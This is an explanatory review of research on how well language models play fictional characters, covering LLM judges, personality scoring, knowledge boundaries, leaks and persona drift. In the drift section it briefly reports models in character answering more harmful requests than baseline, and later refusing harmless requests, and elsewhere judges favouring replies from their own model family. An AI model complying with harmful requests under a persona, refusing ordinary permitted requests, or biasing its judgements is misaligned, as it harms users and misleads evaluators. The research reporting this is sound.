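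In one item, Harry Potter wonders silently why Ron doesn't understand how important this is, and says aloud that he wants to know what Malfoy is up to. Someone replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed. The speaker is Ron, which Harry's thought makes almost obvious. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron 10%. Its stated reason was that the tone was too measured for Ron.

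The best of the 19 models in the main comparison, a slightly earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the speaker in 68.8% of items. GPT-4o, which many researchers have used as a judge, scored 40.9%. GPT-3.5 scored 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. Twenty human volunteers averaged 90.8%.

The two headline figures come from different tests, however. To keep the benchmark difficult, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues discarded every item on which another model, Qwen-max, assigned more than 50% confidence to the right answer. That filter and another for very short replies reduced more than 110,000 items to 28,565, so the 68.8% measures performance on hard cases rather than on ordinary dialogue. The volunteers saw only 50 items, all drawn from those that the model DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Their result shows that people find many of a model's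 confident mistakes easy, but not how far people would beat the models on the full set.

Some of the published examples also have faults. One list of candidates contains both Huck Finn and Huckleberry Finn. Another example marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, although the accompanying analysis correctly identifies the speaker as Tyrion. That may be only a slip in the paper, but if the test's answer key contains such errors, a judge that answers every question correctly will score below 100%.

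In PersonaEval, the judge has to work out which character said a line, whereas a role-play benchmark tells the judge which character it is marking. This difference limits what PersonaEval measures, but the results are still relevant, because a judge that has both profiles and still attributes Ron's line to Hermione would probably give good marks to a Ron who talks like Hermione.

Training a model to play characters did not make it a better judge of them. ByteDance's Doubao models did worse after fine-tuning for role-play, and a small version of the CoSER model could not produce usable answers. Reasoning helped more. QwQ-32B, a reasoning-trained model, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a judge like GPT-5.5 may well do much better, but greater skill would not remove every bias. Zhou, Zhang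 and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour replies from their own family, and a mild preference of this kind could account for all of GPT-5.4's lead in PALATE.

### Asking the judge for less

If judges are poor at overall verdicts, one remedy is to have them score smaller pieces. Shin and colleagues split each reply into sentences and had GPT-4o score each one from 1 to 5 on the relevant personality trait. They left out sentences that reveal nothing about personality, such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!"

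Their main example is a character, neither extroverted nor introverted, who writes an essay about their day. In one version, the writer has coffee, works, talks to a few people and watches a show. In the other, the writer loves a lively brainstorming session, suddenly longs to be alone, then goes out with friends and regrets it. A single overall score puts both essays in the middle of the scale.

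Three measures distinguish the two essays. In a simplified case, the four sentences of the first essay score 3, 3, 3, 3 and those of the second score 5, 1, 5, 1.

- Accuracy is the share of sentences that fall in the target band, here the middle third of the scale. The first essay gets 1 and the second gets 0, although both average exactly 3.
- Internal consistency is 1 − 2σ/(max − min), where σ is the standard deviation of the sentence scores and the scale runs from 1 to 5. The first essay has σ = 0 and gets 1. The second has σ = 2 and gets 1 − 4/4 = 0.
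- Retest consistency compares essays that the model wrote from the same prompt. It measures how far, on average, one would have to move the scores of one essay to turn them into the scores of the other. The distance here is 2 points, which comes to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The real essays got similar scores. The calm one got full marks for accuracy and internal consistency, and the restless one got 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for consistency.

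Shin and colleagues checked GPT-4o's sentence scores against human rankings and found correlations of 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait. Scoring each sentence changes the overall results less than the example suggests, because sentence-level accuracy correlated at 0.91 with accuracy based on one score per reply. A researcher who only wants to rank models could probably keep the simpler method. Sentence scores are more useful for judging individual replies, especially those for characters low in a trait, where the average was often right even though many of the sentences were out of character. Internal consistency adds more new information, since it correlated at only about 0.4 with the older measures.

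The sentence scores also vary with the task. When GPT-4o played fifteen personality types, 73% of its sentences were on target in interviews, 58% in essays and 52% in social media posts. The interview questions contain words associated with the trait, so each question gives the model another cue for the personality it is playing. Benchmarks that rely on interviews may therefore overstate how well a model would stay in character in other tasks.

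It is less clear that the restless essay deserves its low marks. A person midway between extrovert and introvert might enjoy company in the morning and want to be alone by evening. Requiring every sentence to score near the middle rewards blandness. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that judging single sentences can miss the context of the whole, and they present their measures as an addition to overall marks.

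Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, divide the judge's question into parts instead of dividing the text. Their method, PRISM, draws on systemic functional linguistics, a theory that classifies language by what speakers do with it. PRISM covers three aspects of a reply: what the speaker is trying to get done, how the speaker relates to the other person, and the style of the wording. For each aspect, the judge sees three descriptions, one that fits the character (A), one that is vague or mixed (B), and one that does not fit (C). For a very agreeable character, the descriptions of how the speaker relates to others range from warm and accommodating (A) to blunt (C).

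The judge never writes down a mark. PRISM reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the three labels and computes, for each aspect,

e = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C))

The final score is the average of the three values of e. A reply that gets 0.9 for its aim, 0.6 for its stance and 0.3 for its style scores 0.6, and the low third value indicates that the performance went wrong in its style.

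In the hardest of three tests, the judge should score the right combination of profile and reply above two wrong ones. A friend congratulates a woman called Eesha on finishing her book, and the right combination pairs an agreeable profile with a reply thanking him for his kindness. The first wrong combination keeps that profile but uses a reply written for an extraverted Eesha, who invites him out for dinner and drinks. The second keeps the thank-you reply but pairs it with the profile of an anxious person. The table gives results in per cent. A direct judge just gives a mark from 1 to 5.

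| Judge | Method | Right beats wrong, pair by pair (a tie counts half) | Right beats both wrong answers (a tie counts as failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | direct | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | PRISM | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | direct | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | PRISM | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | direct, with the three aspects in its prompt | 79.1 | 46.6 |
| Three human raters, on a sample | direct | 90.5 | 75.0 |

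PRISM lets an old open model beat GPT-5.4 by more than 20 points on the strict measure in the last column, but by under 2 points in the pairwise column, and GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on the two easier tests. Most of the difference must come from ties. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 often gives a 4 to both a good reply and a nearly good one, whereas two averages of probabilities are almost never equal. The pairwise column shows that PRISM does improve the weaker models' judgement, but its most striking figures mainly reflect how coarse a five-point scale is. Li and colleagues also found that switching from a five-point to a seven-point scale noticeably changed how well direct judges did.

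The human row shows that the right answer is debatable. An agreeable person might well invite a friend to dinner, and the three raters, all graduate students in language processing, agreed only moderately. PRISM also needs the judge's internal probabilities, so Li and colleagues ran it only on open models and could not try it on the strongest models.

### Portrayal or recall?

Even a perfect judge might not be able to tell whether a good performance comes from memorised material. Shi and colleagues avoided famous characters partly because models may have memorised them. Memorisation does no harm if the goal is a chatbot that plays Draco Malfoy, Harry Potter's school rival, but it matters if someone uses the score to predict how the model would play a character absent from its training data, such as Selene Orrick.

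Peng and Chen tried to separate the two. They replaced the played character's name throughout the prompt with a placeholder meaning "anonymous character", but kept everyone else's name, so a nameless Harry Potter would still have friends called Ron and Hermione. After the model replied, they restored the real name so that the judge marked both versions under the same conditions. The table shows the average character-consistency score on CharacterEval, where the reward model marks from 1 to 5.

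| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |

Only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant. Its largest drop, from 2.839 to 2.607, was on the measure of the character's behaviour. On RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared the two versions directly and chose the replies from named characters more often. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results are partly due to models' memory of the names. The CharacterEval figures support this but show only a small effect.

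The measured effect of removing a character's name may be an underestimate. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may guess the identity from other clues, and a model that reads about Gryffindor, Potter and Longbottom hardly needs the name Malfoy. Their own example seems to support this, since the unnamed Malfoy sneers at Potter almost as fluently as the named one.

A further experiment casts doubt on what the score measures. Peng and Chen had each model take a personality test in character, with the name still hidden, then added the resulting four-letter type and a general explanation of such types to the prompt. The type came from the model's own answers, so it added no new facts about the character. But GPT-4o's mark for the character's behaviour rose from 2.541 to 3.337, several times as much as it had fallen when the name was hidden, and its mark for variety of expression rose by a similar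 amount. The other two models' marks barely changed. Perhaps the addition led GPT-4o to write more vividly, with more gestures and actions, and the reward model scored this as fidelity.

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares famous characters with newly invented ones. Its 211 character profiles all follow one template with 28 fields. For 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised fan-written encyclopedia pages. For the other 102, a language model first wrote new stories, which Claude then summarised in the same way. The profiles average roughly 550 to 620 words and contain about 135 to 160 separate facts.

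Five open models played all the characters, and GPT-4o scored their performances. On PersonaGym's five-point scale, each model's average scores for famous and invented characters differed by at most 0.07. In CoSER's acted scenes, averages ranged from about 21 to 43 points. Every model scored higher with invented characters, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2. A character's morality affected the scores much more than its fame did.

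The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4o's loss of 0.09 and the largest gap that Jun and colleagues found on PersonaGym, 0.07, are both small on a five-point scale, though the scorers differ. Treating the model as a mixture of speakers gives a more basic explanation. The name "Draco Malfoy" is enough to identify a speaker, but so is a profile with 150 facts, so adding the name to that profile changes little. With a thinner profile, the name supplies information that the profile lacks. Jun and colleagues limit their result to rich, carefully matched profiles and say that familiarity may matter when the profile is sparse or poor.

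Peng and Chen also kept the same characters and removed their names, whereas Jun and colleagues compared famous characters with invented ones, which might differ in other ways. A language model wrote the stories behind the invented characters, so they may be easy for language models to play, which could hide a real advantage of fame. Jun and colleagues partly addressed this problem by swapping the personal attributes of famous and invented characters and leaving the rest of each profile unchanged. With the two models they tested, PersonaGym scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18 in both directions, so invented characters did not score higher when given famous characters' attributes.

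A high score for a famous character is weak evidence that the model can portray an unfamiliar one if the profile is short, but much better evidence if the profile is long. CharacterBench's question about Deng Shichang's ship is an extreme example of weak evidence because it tests only recall.

### What the character does

All the methods so far mark words. A model playing a vegan could describe her principles beautifully and then order the beef lasagne. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, therefore check what the persona chooses. The model receives a full profile with hundreds of attributes and then an everyday errand that never mentions the trait under test. For the vegan, the errand is dinner, and it takes four forms:

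- a questionnaire with a choice of dishes;
- a chat in which a scripted assistant keeps suggesting animal products, with lines like "just one salmon night?";
- an order on a restaurant's website;
- an order in a desktop app, which the model operates by looking at the screen and clicking.

Programs carry out nearly four-fifths of the benchmark's checks, such as whether the final order contains meat. An LLM judge decides only where the evidence is free text, mostly in the chats. This makes the totals fairly stable. When Huang and colleagues ran two models three times each, the standard deviation of the pass rate on each of the four forms was at most 2 points.

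Across 2,460 tasks and 867 traits, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lowest of the twenty models, at 50.5%. Leading models of 2026 can evidently act on a trait most of the time without being reminded of it.

Results are less consistent across settings. Huang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 140 tasks that exist in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the tasks in each form, but only 64.3% in all four. Some drop is expected, because passing all four forms is harder than passing one. If Astra's failures in the four forms were unrelated, it would pass all four about 52% of the time, so it is more consistent than the 64.3% alone suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, passed 37.9% of the tasks in all four forms.

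Comparing the questionnaire with the app comes closest to testing whether models do what they say they would. GPT-6 Astra failed in the app on 14.3% of the errands it passed on the questionnaire, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed on 30.8%. All six models did better on the questionnaire than in the app, although Astra's overall gap of 5 points could be due to chance. Some of the app failures may be misplaced clicks rather than lapses of character, since operating software from screenshots is a separate skill.

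Fifteen of the twenty models had their lowest pass rate in chat, where the other speaker pushes them away from the persona's preferences. Many role-play benchmarks don't include this pressure, so they may be too easy even as tests of conversation.

In the clearest cases, the model operates the software competently but still makes the wrong choice. One persona is sceptical of social media and has to choose apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed the setup but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, which scored lower than both overall, chose a weather app that asks for few permissions and an encrypted notes app that stores everything on the device.

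## Can a model keep to what its character knows?

A model can also break character by using knowledge its character lacks. Suppose it plays Harry Potter in his first year at Hogwarts, his school of magic, and a user asks who his wife is. A large chat model has almost certainly learned the answer, which appears in the last book of the series, but Harry couldn't know it at eleven. The limit of what a character could know at a given point in the story is the character's knowledge boundary.

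*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes this question among thousands that test for three kinds of error. The first is overreach, where a character states a fact he could not know, as Harry does if he names Ginny Weasley. The second is getting his own life wrong, as Harry does if a user asks how he got into Slytherin and he tells the story, although he belongs to Gryffindor. The third is false ignorance, as when his friend Ron, who saw him receive an invisibility cloak at Christmas, claims to know nothing about it. A model could pass a test of overreach alone by having every character claim to know nothing.

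### Teaching Beethoven not to code

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, used the term "character hallucination" for a model showing knowledge its character wouldn't have, and tried to train models to avoid it. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model, and chose nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They used GPT-3.5 to expand each character's biography into about 1,400 to 2,200 scenes with dialogue and private thoughts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA on each set. They also used GPT-3.5 to write fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which an inquisitive person keeps pressing the character about something outside the character's world and the character responds with bewilderment.

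They then asked the models playing Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a standard method for sorting a list, in the programming language Python. The copy trained with protective scenes said it didn't understand the question. A copy trained without them answered it, as did Alpaca, a chat model built on the same LLaMA. ChatGPT's Beethoven said he was not familiar with Python, but then compared composing music to arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm, a mistake much like Dayu's remark about computers.

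Shao and colleagues support their case for protective scenes mainly with examples like this one. Python is also an easy topic to refuse, because a model could learn to act baffled by anything modern without tracking what Beethoven knew in a given year.

### Characters in the middle of a story

TimeChara removes that shortcut by asking only about the character's own story. Its 10,895 items place 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* at particular moments in the plot. GPT-4 extracted scenes from the books, summarised each in a sentence and listed who was present. Ahn and colleagues used these records to label each item by whether the event lies in the character's future and whether the character saw it. The LLM judge receives this label, so its scoring doesn't depend on recalling the plot.

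The prompt names the book and the moment, and tells the model not to mention anything that happens later. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that were consistent with the label, on a sample of 600 items.

| Type of question | Example | Main error it exposes | Prompt only | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | First-year Harry: who is your wife? | overreach | 46.0 | 94.5 |
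| Past event, character absent | Hermione: did you see Harry get the cloak? | overreach | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Past event, character present | Ron: did you see Harry get the cloak? | false ignorance | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| General past knowledge | First-year Harry: how did you become a Slytherin? | own life wrong | 65.5 | 68.5 |

To produce the hints, Ahn and colleagues had GPT-4o itself work out which book and chapter the question referred to, and whether the character was in the scene. If the event was in the character's future, they added a note telling the model not to answer. The jump from 46.0 to 94.5 shows that GPT-4o could usually place the event but didn't use that ability when it spoke as Harry. Some hints were wrong, though, and caused Ron to deny things he had seen.

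Extra information can make overreach worse. GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events fell from 46.5 to 33.5 when a search program supplied it with relevant passages from anywhere in the series. Personality scoring also slightly favoured overreach. GPT-4o's personality score dropped from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7 with the hints, and Ahn and colleagues observed that the judge seemed to give higher scores to characters who disclosed information freely.

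### Mistakes about the character's own life

In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024, presented at EMNLP 2025), Zhang, Nie and colleagues put false statements in the questions. They collected 495 true memories for the nine characters of Character-LLM and altered each in two ways, which gave 990 questions. One kind of question contains a mistake the character should be able to correct. For example, Beethoven is told that his friend Karl Amenda taught him the violin, when his teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. The other kind includes something from outside the character's world. Martin Luther King is told that his father was Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and should be puzzled or decline to answer.

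GPT-4o corrected 44.2% of the mistakes about the character's own life and properly handled 52.2% of the material foreign to the character. Llama 3 70B did better on the foreign material, handling 65.0% properly, but corrected only 32.7% of the mistakes about the character's life. The marking is strict. A King who simply replies that he is not the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, fails for not being puzzled, even though he only repeated what the question told him.

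The two kinds of error respond to different remedies. Showing GPT-3.5 four worked examples raised its score on foreign material from 25% to 61%, but its score on the character's own life only from 24% to 26%. Giving it passages from the character's Wikipedia article instead raised its score on foreign material by 3 points and on the character's own life by 23. Apparently the model needed facts to get Beethoven's teachers right, and examples of how a baffled person talks to play ignorance. A single "knowledge" score would hide this difference. CharacterBench scores the two separately, as fact accuracy and boundary consistency, and uses human-written questions for the second.

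### The price of saying nothing

False ignorance gets the least attention. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test it alongside overreach in *Staying In Character*, using 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. In 2,442 of them, the character could know the answer at that point in the story. In the other 1,944, the right choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". For instance, Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a correct deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade wasn't in the room.

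To combine the two results, Tang and colleagues use a weighted harmonic mean. If a is the share of answerable questions the model gets right and r is the share of unanswerable ones it declines, the score is

(2442 + 1944) / (2442/a + 1944/r)

One version of the system declined 93.1% of what it should have declined but recalled only 10.8% of what the character knew. It chose correctly on about 47% of all questions, but its score under the formula was 17.8%. An ordinary retrieval system had the opposite weakness. It recalled 63.8% but declined only 10.0%, and scored 18.9%.

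The full system, ReverieMem, tags each fact with the characters who could know it and searches only those the speaking character could know. It scored 73.3%, against 38.7% for the best of six alternatives. The same kind of tag determines which answers count as correct, so the comparison favours ReverieMem. Still, the result shows that a model can keep to what its character knows fairly well when something outside the model sets those limits.

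### The models of 2026

Most of these results are for older models. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. It first asked each character whether he or she knew of some modern concept, or of a person or thing from another world. In a separate run, it asked a factual question about the same subject, with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline.

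| Model | Correctly says the character doesn't know of it (%) | Declines the factual question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 |

The models usually recognise the limits of their character's knowledge but often don't keep to them. Han and colleagues also checked that the models had the knowledge they should have held back. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) points out that keeping quiet about a fact is trivial for a model that never learned it. For questions about people and things from other worlds, Han and colleagues took the cases in which the model denied knowing the subject but then picked the right answer, and asked it a related question while it played the subject itself. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 510 of 519 such cases.

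In each step, however, the right response is always the same, so a model that always said no and always declined would get full marks. CHARM therefore cannot detect when a model denies knowing something its character knows. Its exam-like format may also lead a model to pick an answer when it would have stayed in character in conversation.

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) puts the secret in the prompt and lets the character speak freely. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish is standing near two mechanics discussing, in Spanish, a mirror hidden in the warehouse. The prompt includes their words and a list of the languages the character speaks. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said.

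Each of the 480 scenes has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs. Zhang subtracts the percentage of replies that mention the twin's hidden fact from the percentage that mention the scene's own, so lucky guesses cancel out. Across eleven open models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. Yet when Zhang asked the models out of character, ten of the eleven correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character didn't understand the language.

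The leading proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked by at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 by at most 5.4. They did not do this by pretending the character knew less than it did, since they still shared what the character was entitled to know in about 99% of the control scenes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked by 26 points on unknown languages, but by only 3 when Zhang let it reason at length.

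Some of this success depends on the format of the prompt. The open model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. A combination of four such changes took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21, but GPT-6 Sol and three others stayed at or below 1 point even then. Zhang's prompts mark the boundary explicitly, whereas in CHARM the model has to work out what the character could know, so it is too early to conclude that these models have solved the problem.

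### Why ignorance is hard to play

A profile describes the character a model should play but doesn't remove anything the model has learned. When a user asks Beethoven about Python, the question itself prompts the model to recall knowledge that Beethoven should lack. Zhang confirmed that access matters by using a program to replace each hidden event with only what the character could observe, which reduced the average leak across four kinds of secret from 61 points to zero. Game developers can remove secrets from a prompt this way, but not facts stored in the model's parameters.

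Post-training adds pressure to answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) argues that training a model only on correct answers teaches it to guess when it should admit ignorance. Developers also reward helpfulness, and a character who has never heard of the subject is rarely helpful. But according to the EMNLP study, models also typically learn to refuse during post-training, so the same training may produce both a model's tendency to answer and its ability to decline.

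Role-play also seems to confuse some models about time. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 18.7% of the questions about years after the figure's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 9.6%. A model playing Marie Curie, asked for the 46th president, first said it didn't know, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." The prompt included an instruction to output only the answer, which may have made the models less likely to decline.

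In role-play, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered also fell from 100% to 92%. When Bai and colleagues asked whether the figure was dead or alive, Llama was always right out of character but only 88.9% of the time in character. Some overreach may therefore happen because the model misjudges the limits of what its character knows, but this can't explain all of it. When Han and colleagues tested the same Llama model, it correctly classified the subject as unknown to the character in 94.1% of cases, yet it declined only 37.5% of the factual questions.

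### Does a leak reveal the Assistant?

On the actor view, a leak is the kind of slip a careless actor would make. So when a model playing Beethoven writes Python code, it need not mean that the Assistant is speaking, even though the Assistant knows Python and Beethoven doesn't.

The inference also assumes that a model with no assistant persona would not have revealed the knowledge, and there are reasons to doubt this. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* remarks, without measuring it, that base models also struggle to "unknow" what they know. In Character-LLM, the Beethoven model trained without protective scenes was built on a base model with no assistant training, yet it still answered the Python question. This is only one example, and the model may have picked up some of a chat model's habits from its training scenes, which GPT-3.5 wrote.

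Prediction alone could also produce such a leak. Any text in which someone asks Beethoven about Python has a modern author, who is probably writing a joke or a classroom exercise and may well have Beethoven answer. If we think of the model as a mixture of speakers, the question shifts probability towards speakers who have heard of Python. A base model could update correctly on this evidence and still produce a Beethoven who knows how to code.

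Zhang suggests a similar explanation for why models leak secrets in the prompt. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice, so a model trained on fiction learns to continue a scene using all the facts. To test this, Zhang asked the open models to write the character's line as the author of the scene. They leaked by 76 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 81 for speech the character couldn't hear, compared with 82 and 87 when they spoke as the character on the same prompts. This is what we would expect if the models were writing fiction either way. But they were all chat models, so an Assistant could have been posing as the author in one case and playing the character in the other.

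Most of the proprietary models hardly leaked in Zhang's scenes despite their extensive post-training and well-developed assistant personas, which is evidence against a simple link between leaks and assistant training. A more direct test would run the same scenes on a base model and on the chat model made from it. If both leaked equally, the leaks would not be evidence about the Assistant. If the chat model leaked more, post-training would be partly responsible, but the cause could still be a habit of answering questions rather than a second agent. The manner of a leak may be more revealing than the leaked fact, because a Beethoven who supplies neatly formatted code and offers further help has taken on the Assistant's voice as well as its knowledge.

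## Does the character keep its voice and personality?

The chat model Gemma 3 27B played Lestat de Lioncourt, the flamboyant, centuries-old vampire of *Queen of the Damned*, through a 102-round interview about his childhood, hobbies and hopes. When researchers then asked what kind of drug crack is, the reply began, "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant." The model answered as an assistant instead of as Lestat, which is a different failure from giving him knowledge he shouldn't have.

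### A hundred rounds in character

Persona drift is the loss of an assigned character over the course of a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured it in seven chat models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight characters from RoleBench, among them Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. Each conversation lasted 102 rounds. In some, an interviewer asked the character about itself. In others, the character responded to requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. As a baseline, the models also had both kinds of conversation with no assigned character.

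An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge (agreement with the character's background), style (agreement with the character's personality and values), and in-character consistency (no remarks about being a language model). All three scores fell as the conversations went on. With everyday requests, they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, the drop became significant only in the final rounds. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the profile was still available to them at the end.

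Everyday requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe, give a character like the vampire Lestat little chance to show his personality, which might explain the low scores. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore also cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the character the same test questions after each cut. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise got worse as the conversation grew longer, but by about as much after interviews as after everyday requests. Scores may therefore fall faster with everyday requests partly because the model expresses less of Lestat's personality in replies such as recipes, and less because it becomes unable to answer as Lestat when a question calls for it.

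Most of the changes made the characters more like the baseline, the model with no character. The researchers interviewed the characters to estimate their Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Over time, these traits moved away from their reference values and towards those of the baseline. A program that detects telltale combinations of words found the same shift. Words typical of a character, such as "Magnificent" for the vain hunter Gaston, became rarer, and words typical of the baseline, such as "As an AI", became more common. By the last round, 41% fewer patterns distinguished the characters from the baseline.

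A rising refusal rate does not always mean that the model has returned to its Assistant persona. At first, the characters answered more harmful requests than the baseline did, and over time they came to refuse about as many. But in interviews they also refused more and more harmless requests, which the baseline usually answered, and some of those refusals were in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff replied that she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

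Larger models drifted less, though even the largest drifted significantly. Over long conversations of everyday requests, the quality of ordinary answers fell both with and without a character, so role-play does not explain all of the decline.

### What a reminder restores

Newer models also drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models by having them play a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The study compared several ways of reminding the model of its character across 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. The judges saw only those four messages, not the student's profile.

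| What the model received along the way | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| a fixed two-sentence reminder | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22 to 27% |
| the whole profile again | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35 to 38% |
| an instruction about the symptoms that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the reminders began. The ranges come from two schedules, one that gave reminders at fixed points and one that gave them only when the score had moved too far from its starting level. The choice of schedule made no consistent difference.

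The tailored instructions worked best, but they had an unfair advantage. A separate model wrote them after seeing the judges' scores for each symptom, and the same judges then scored the result.

Repeating the profile is the more informative case because it tells the model nothing new. When the model received the profile again at fixed points, the symptom score rose by about 0.8 points on average over the intervals that included a repetition and fell by about 5.2 over the others, though the second figure includes the steep early drop before any reminders. Evidently the model could still portray the symptoms but had stopped doing so without a reminder. Leins and colleagues cite similar earlier findings, in which models described their character correctly when asked directly but gradually stopped portraying it in free conversation.

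The fall from 27.5 to 7.6 may overstate the drift. A real student who has just told a friend about forgotten homework might well change the subject, and a judge who sees only the next four messages would then record fewer symptoms. Without human conversations for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from drift and how much from ordinary changes of subject.

### Characters who ought to change

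Characters in novels change, so a model should not always keep a character's personality the same. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model changes with the character. It divides the character's development into phases and asks the character the same question in each one. For example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter ten years later and asks for help. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and agree near the end.

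The full dataset covers 87 characters from 19 novels. For the main test, Song and colleagues used five novels and 1,754 scenarios, for which human annotators had confirmed how the characters develop. Some scenarios come from the book, some are new situations in the same world, and others move the character to another era. An LLM judge scores the model's action and reasoning from 1 to 100 against a reference answer for that phase of the character's development. It also checks whether the answers change in the right direction across phases.

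DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52.4 when the prompt gave only the character's name and the current chapter. Adding relevant material from the book raised the score to 57.7 at best, while a summary of the character's development up to that chapter raised it to 62.4. The summary beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points on scenes from the book, but by 7.7 points on scenes set in other eras, where no passage supplies the answer. All six models did best with such a summary.

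A summary of another character's development, in the same format, did not help two of the three models tested. For the two ordinary chat models in this test, the name of the changing trait and a label for the current phase worked nearly as well as the full summary, which was about forty times as long. The models could play an early or a late Harry once they knew which was wanted, but they were poor at working out which one. Hints about the moment in the story similarly helped GPT-4o in TimeChara.

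How much the summaries help is less certain, because the same automated process generated both the summaries and the reference answers. A summary may therefore help a model match that process's interpretation of the novel, which other readers might dispute. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the right answer for each phase, raised one model's overall score from 60.2 to 68.2, but only one of three judges found that its answers developed better from phase to phase.

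*ArcANE* also shows that, in tests of drift, a slide towards the assistant persona could look like a character's moral growth. Harry goes from punishing his enemies to forgiving them, and Lestat becomes more compassionate, according to his profile. The assistant persona is forgiving and compassionate throughout, so a model that drifted towards it would get the late phases right for the wrong reason. Only its answers for the early phases would reveal the mistake.

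### What a character says about itself

Most personality tests measure how a character describes itself. In a questionnaire, the character rates how far it agrees with statements about itself, while in an interview such as InCharacter's, it answers open questions and a judge infers its traits. People's answers to such questions predict their behaviour to some extent. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the same is true of chat models.

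In one study, twelve chat models completed a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game in which each extra card could bring a gain or a loss. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would give in. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would give.

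These results concern the models' default personality. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues then assigned a highly agreeable character and measured how well a model's scores could reveal that the prompt contained it. They used logistic regression, in which

log odds(agreeable character in the prompt) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

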